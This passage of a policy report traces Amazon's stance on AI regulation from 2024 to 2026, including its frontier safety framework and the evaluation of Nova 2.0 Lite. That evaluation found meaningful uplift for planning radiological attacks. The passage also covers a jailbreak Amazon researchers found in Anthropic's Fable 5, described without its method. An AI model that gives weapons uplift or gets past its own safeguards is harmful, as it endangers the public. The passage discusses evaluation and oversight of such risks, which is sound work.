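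Regulating uses works less well for a general model, which has no single use. A model that recommends shoes might also help someone write malicious software. Rules for hospitals and banks would not prevent that, because criminals would not follow them. The developer is best placed to prevent it, because it can test the model and add safeguards before release. A law aimed only at uses would put most of the duties on Amazon's customers, as Punke's facial recognition guidelines had, and leave the developer's duties to voluntary commitments.

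Amazon also wanted rules that worked across borders. Foster told the committee that AWS hoped to see the White House commitments "internationalized through an international consensus", according to openparliament.ca. Amazon sells the same cloud services in dozens of countries, and following one set of rules is cheaper than following many. It wanted those rules to be flexible, and urged the United States to work with Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia to promote the flexible American model as an alternative to a "one-size-fits-all approach". None of those three countries then had a general AI law.

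### Promises or law

Zapolsky's July 2024 post, on the first anniversary of the White House commitments, called on companies and governments to align on responsible AI policies around the world. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, responded on 1 August in *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024). It welcomed the watermarks and service cards and did not single Amazon out as unusually risky. But it argued that shareholders reward executives for profits, not for keeping informal promises, so it wanted minimum safety standards in law, with real financial penalties. Companies could help write the standards, but independent evaluators would decide whether a company had met them, and the government could then order changes.

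Duffy made a similar point in Aspen later that month, saying that corporate governance was designed to manage risk to investors, not to society.

DeVore gave Amazon's best reply on the same panel, though he was answering the moderator and not the Center. According to the transcript, Technology Policy Institute's *How Should We Regulate the Digital World?* (2025), he argued that nobody yet knew what generative AI's main benefits or harms would be, and that by the time a legislature had passed detailed rules, the risks they addressed would probably be out of date. His example was the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers had nearly finished but had to revise when generative AI reached the public. He argued that flexible commitments worked out between industry and government could change as people learned more.

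He was right about the speed, and a law that prescribed particular tests in 2023 would have become outdated. But the Center wanted someone other than the company to judge the results, not a fixed list of tests, and an independent evaluator can update its methods as easily as Amazon can. The European example also supports both sides, since lawmakers revised the act to cover general models before they passed it. If harms are hard to foresee, that is a reason to write flexible rules, and perhaps to wait before writing some of them, but not a reason to let a company judge its own results.

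Amazon was less opposed to binding law than this exchange suggests. In its 2024 case for federal rules, it wrote that it was committed to developing AI responsibly and that regulation "should require others to do the same". The two sides disagreed about who would check compliance, and Amazon made no proposal on that point.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Amazon and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea, so the agreement came closer to the international consensus Foster had asked for. The text covers frontier models, meaning general models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Wang and colleagues group the aims of its eight commitments as better risk management, accountability and openness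 to outsiders.

The White House commitments called for companies to test their models and report on them, but did not specify what test result should stop a release. The Seoul text was meant to fill that gap. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, that set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company would explain how it meant to keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

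A company might, for example, set its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, beyond what a search engine would provide. If tests show that a new model does this, the company trains it to refuse such requests, filters its answers, restricts access, and then has people try to get around the safeguards. If they succeed, the company must keep the model off the market and may have to stop developing it.

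Every step in that sequence depends on the company's judgement. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and it can interpret "substantial help" broadly or narrowly. The text allows for advice on thresholds from governments and other outsiders, but only as appropriate. Companies must explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. There is no penalty for breaking the promise. Even so, critics can judge a company's conduct against a published threshold, which is more definite than a promise of "responsible deployment".

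The promise is in tension with Zapolsky's warning, three months earlier, against regulating what does not yet exist. A threshold is a rule written before a danger appears, so that a company does not have to decide under commercial pressure. Amazon could answer that a company can correct a bad threshold in weeks, while Congress might take years to amend a bad law. That distinction is fair, but in making it Amazon would concede that it can be useful to set limits before harm occurs.

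Amazon did not emphasize the commitments it had signed in Seoul. Zapolsky's anniversary post, two months later, praised the summit for laying the groundwork for "international interoperability" but did not mention thresholds or the promise to stop.

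## Amazon on frontier model safety, EU rules and US state laws, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, Amazon published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. It covers models that Amazon develops, chiefly the Nova family, but not other companies' models that AWS sells access to, such as those of Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor.

### How the framework works

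In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon names three dangers and sets for each a "critical capability threshold", a level of ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it.

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Give interactive, expert-level instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
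| Hacking | Enable a moderately skilled person to find new, high-value security flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate work on models that pose severe risks, such as ones that speed up weapons development |

A model crosses the threshold for weapons and hacking only if its help goes materially beyond what people can get from public research or existing tools. A model that only repeats what a web search would find stays below the threshold, even if its answers are alarming. Amazon put no number on "material" or "reliably", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. A number would be hard to set because no experiment can let volunteers finish building a weapon.

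Amazon first tests the limits of what a model can do. It uses automated benchmarks, attacks by specialists, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. If the model reaches a threshold, the developers add safeguards. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and tighten control over the weights. Amazon then retests the model with the safeguards in place, and promises not to deploy it until the safeguards are adequate.

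The evaluation team reports any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice president responsible for developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Nobody outside Amazon has a say in that decision, though Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluation when it launches a model.

The framework includes most of what Amazon promised in Seoul, but it omits the promise to stop developing a model that no safeguard can make safe enough. It rules out only deploying such a model, and Amazon used similar wording in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The omission matters most for automated AI research, because a company could use such a model in its own laboratories for months without releasing it.

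Thresholds of this kind are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon among twelve companies with published policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, also gave Amazon feedback while the company was writing its framework.

### The test of Nova 2.0 Lite

In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) reported how Amazon applied these rules to one of its most capable reasoning models. They concluded that the model stayed below all three thresholds.

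Benchmarks alone could not have settled whether the model crossed the threshold for weapons. On a difficult test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 29%, while expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. This score does not put the model over the threshold, because a beginner may be unable to follow even correct advice in a laboratory, but it does make the evidence from human participants much more important.

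Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The firm found that the model was below the overall weapons threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The model helped with the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics.

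Krishna and colleagues do not report the size of this effect or the result of any retest with the new filters. They write that the model was below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but do not say so separately for radiological ones. Under the framework, reliable help with any one of the four should be enough to cross the threshold, whatever the average across them. Better planning is still far from reliably building and using a weapon, and releasing the model may well have been the right decision, but an outsider would need the missing figures to judge.

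For hacking, Amazon's testers used 40 benchmark challenges and then practice networks. On the networks, they let the model work alone, gave it more context where it failed, and then paired it with a person. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security tests. At one point Krishna and colleagues describe the threshold as help for a "non-expert", but the framework and their final assessment refer to moderately skilled people. A beginner needs more help to become a capable hacker, so the "non-expert" threshold would let more dangerous models pass.

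The model was furthest from the threshold in AI research. In one task it had to repair a damaged language model using parts of an intact one. It found the right part to copy but did not check whether the part would fit. In another it kept redesigning a model and overlooked the need to train it. METR reviewed Amazon's tests without repeating them, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, and agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite had not crossed this threshold.

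Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agree the model "is safe for public release", but METR's statement covers only automated AI research, Nemesys studied only weapons, and the evaluation names no outside reviewer for hacking. Amazon had still made some progress since the end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that it had met its White House promise of independent testing.

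### Amazon and the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, whatever customers use them for. In 2024 Amazon had argued for regulating uses of AI and had left duties of this kind to voluntary commitments. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act's duties.

While independent experts were drafting the code, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked the European Commission to keep it "as simple as possible" to avoid redundant reporting and unnecessary paperwork (Euronews, 2025). After the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents Amazon, still called it disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Three weeks later,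 Amazon was among the first 26 companies to sign (Kroet, 2025).

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The code creates no legal duties of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, and a company that refuses to sign must still obey the act. Signing offers a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

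Amazon signed all three chapters. The transparency chapter requires it to document its models, and the code supplies a standard form for this. The copyright chapter requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk. A company with such a model must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect its weights, report serious incidents, and send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the model.

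That last chapter goes further than Amazon's framework. It names four risks that companies must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Amazon's framework has no threshold for manipulation and covers loss of control only indirectly, through automated AI research. The chapter also lets a regulator question Amazon's judgement about its own tests.

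The EU has since postponed much of the act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The dates below come from the law firm Cooley's summary of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026.

| Obligation | Applies from | Original date, if postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most dangerous practices | 2 February 2025 | |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | |
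| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent | 2 December 2026 | |
| High-risk uses, including hiring, credit, biometrics and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
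| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Industry and member states had complained that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Amazon's joint request with its rivals concerned the code, so it does not show that Amazon sought this delay. But the delay affects the kind of police use at issue in the Rekognition dispute. One of the postponed rules will generally require two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police work. In his guideline, Punke called for human review but did not require a second person.

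Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, examine models and order changes, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of Amazon's 2024 sales of about $638 billion would be roughly $19 billion.

### State laws and standards set by industry

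Amazon had complained about a patchwork of US state laws, and in 2025 it reportedly lobbied to suspend them. In May the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the effort, reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

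The moratorium would have ended the patchwork of state laws without replacing it with a national standard, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's 2024 call for federal rules that would bind its competitors too. In 2020, Amazon argued that its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software would give Congress time to write a law, and Congress has still not passed one. A supporter could make the same argument for the moratorium on state laws, but a pause that binds only the states removes much of the pressure on Congress to act.

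Such a pause would have blocked laws like California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. For those companies, the state can enforce the kind of commitment that Amazon made in Seoul.

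Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, argued in June 2025 for standards set by industry. The chief security officer is one of the executives to whom Amazon's evaluation team must report a dangerous model. His view has a good practical case, because engineers who deal with attacks every day know more about defending a model than most legislators do. Card companies wrote the security standard for handling payment card data and enforce it through contracts, but they lose money to fraud, which gives them a reason to be strict. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the model's developer.

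Schmidt's argument is compatible with Amazon's earlier call for federal rules, as long as industry writes the technical details and a law makes them binding. The EU's arrangement is similar, except that independent experts drafted its code. But if industry standards replaced the law, a careless competitor could ignore them, and Amazon would lose the level playing field it had asked for.

### The warning about Anthropic's model

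In June 2026 a warning from Amazon helped prompt the federal government to restrict a frontier model. Anthropic had released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop people from using its considerable hacking abilities. Amazon's researchers found a way around those safeguards and notified Anthropic.

The fullest account comes from Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. Two people familiar with Amazon told them that Jassy, by then Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

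The next evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the underlying model, Mythos 5, without government approval. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

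Amazon has not confirmed the call. In a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. It is also unclear who started the process. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

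Jassy's warning probably led to the restrictions, but several reports suggest that officials were already inclined to act. According to The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. These accounts do not show that Jassy asked for or expected the controls.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the restrictions hurt Anthropic. That makes it less likely that Jassy gave the warning for commercial gain, though Amazon also develops competing models and sells cloud services to governments that worry about attacks.

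Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Whether other models could find them would be the central question under Amazon's own framework, because its hacking threshold counts only help that goes materially beyond existing tools. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the issue serious and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier notice of a national security threat. Without the details of the jailbreak, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met Amazon's standard.

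The episode also showed a drawback of leaving AI safety to flexible arrangements between companies and government. Anthropic had no statute defining in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model, so officials used export controls and set the terms in an afternoon. A law with defined tests and a right of appeal might have been slower, but companies could have planned for it.

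### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Bezos attended the White House lunch where executives agreed the text, but he had stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021.

Stan reported that the one-page accord sets no penalties or timeline. Mascellino (2026) wrote in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that its voluntary terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

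Amazon's reason for staying out of the accord is unclear. Amazon and Microsoft both run large cloud businesses and have invested heavily in AI companies that accepted the terms, so each may have thought its partner's participation was enough. Google, though, is in much the same position and took part. The accord was also the kind of flexible, voluntary American agreement Amazon had praised in 2024. But Amazon's own framework doesn't provide for audits of its safety testing or a role for the board, so signing would have committed it to more than it had already promised.
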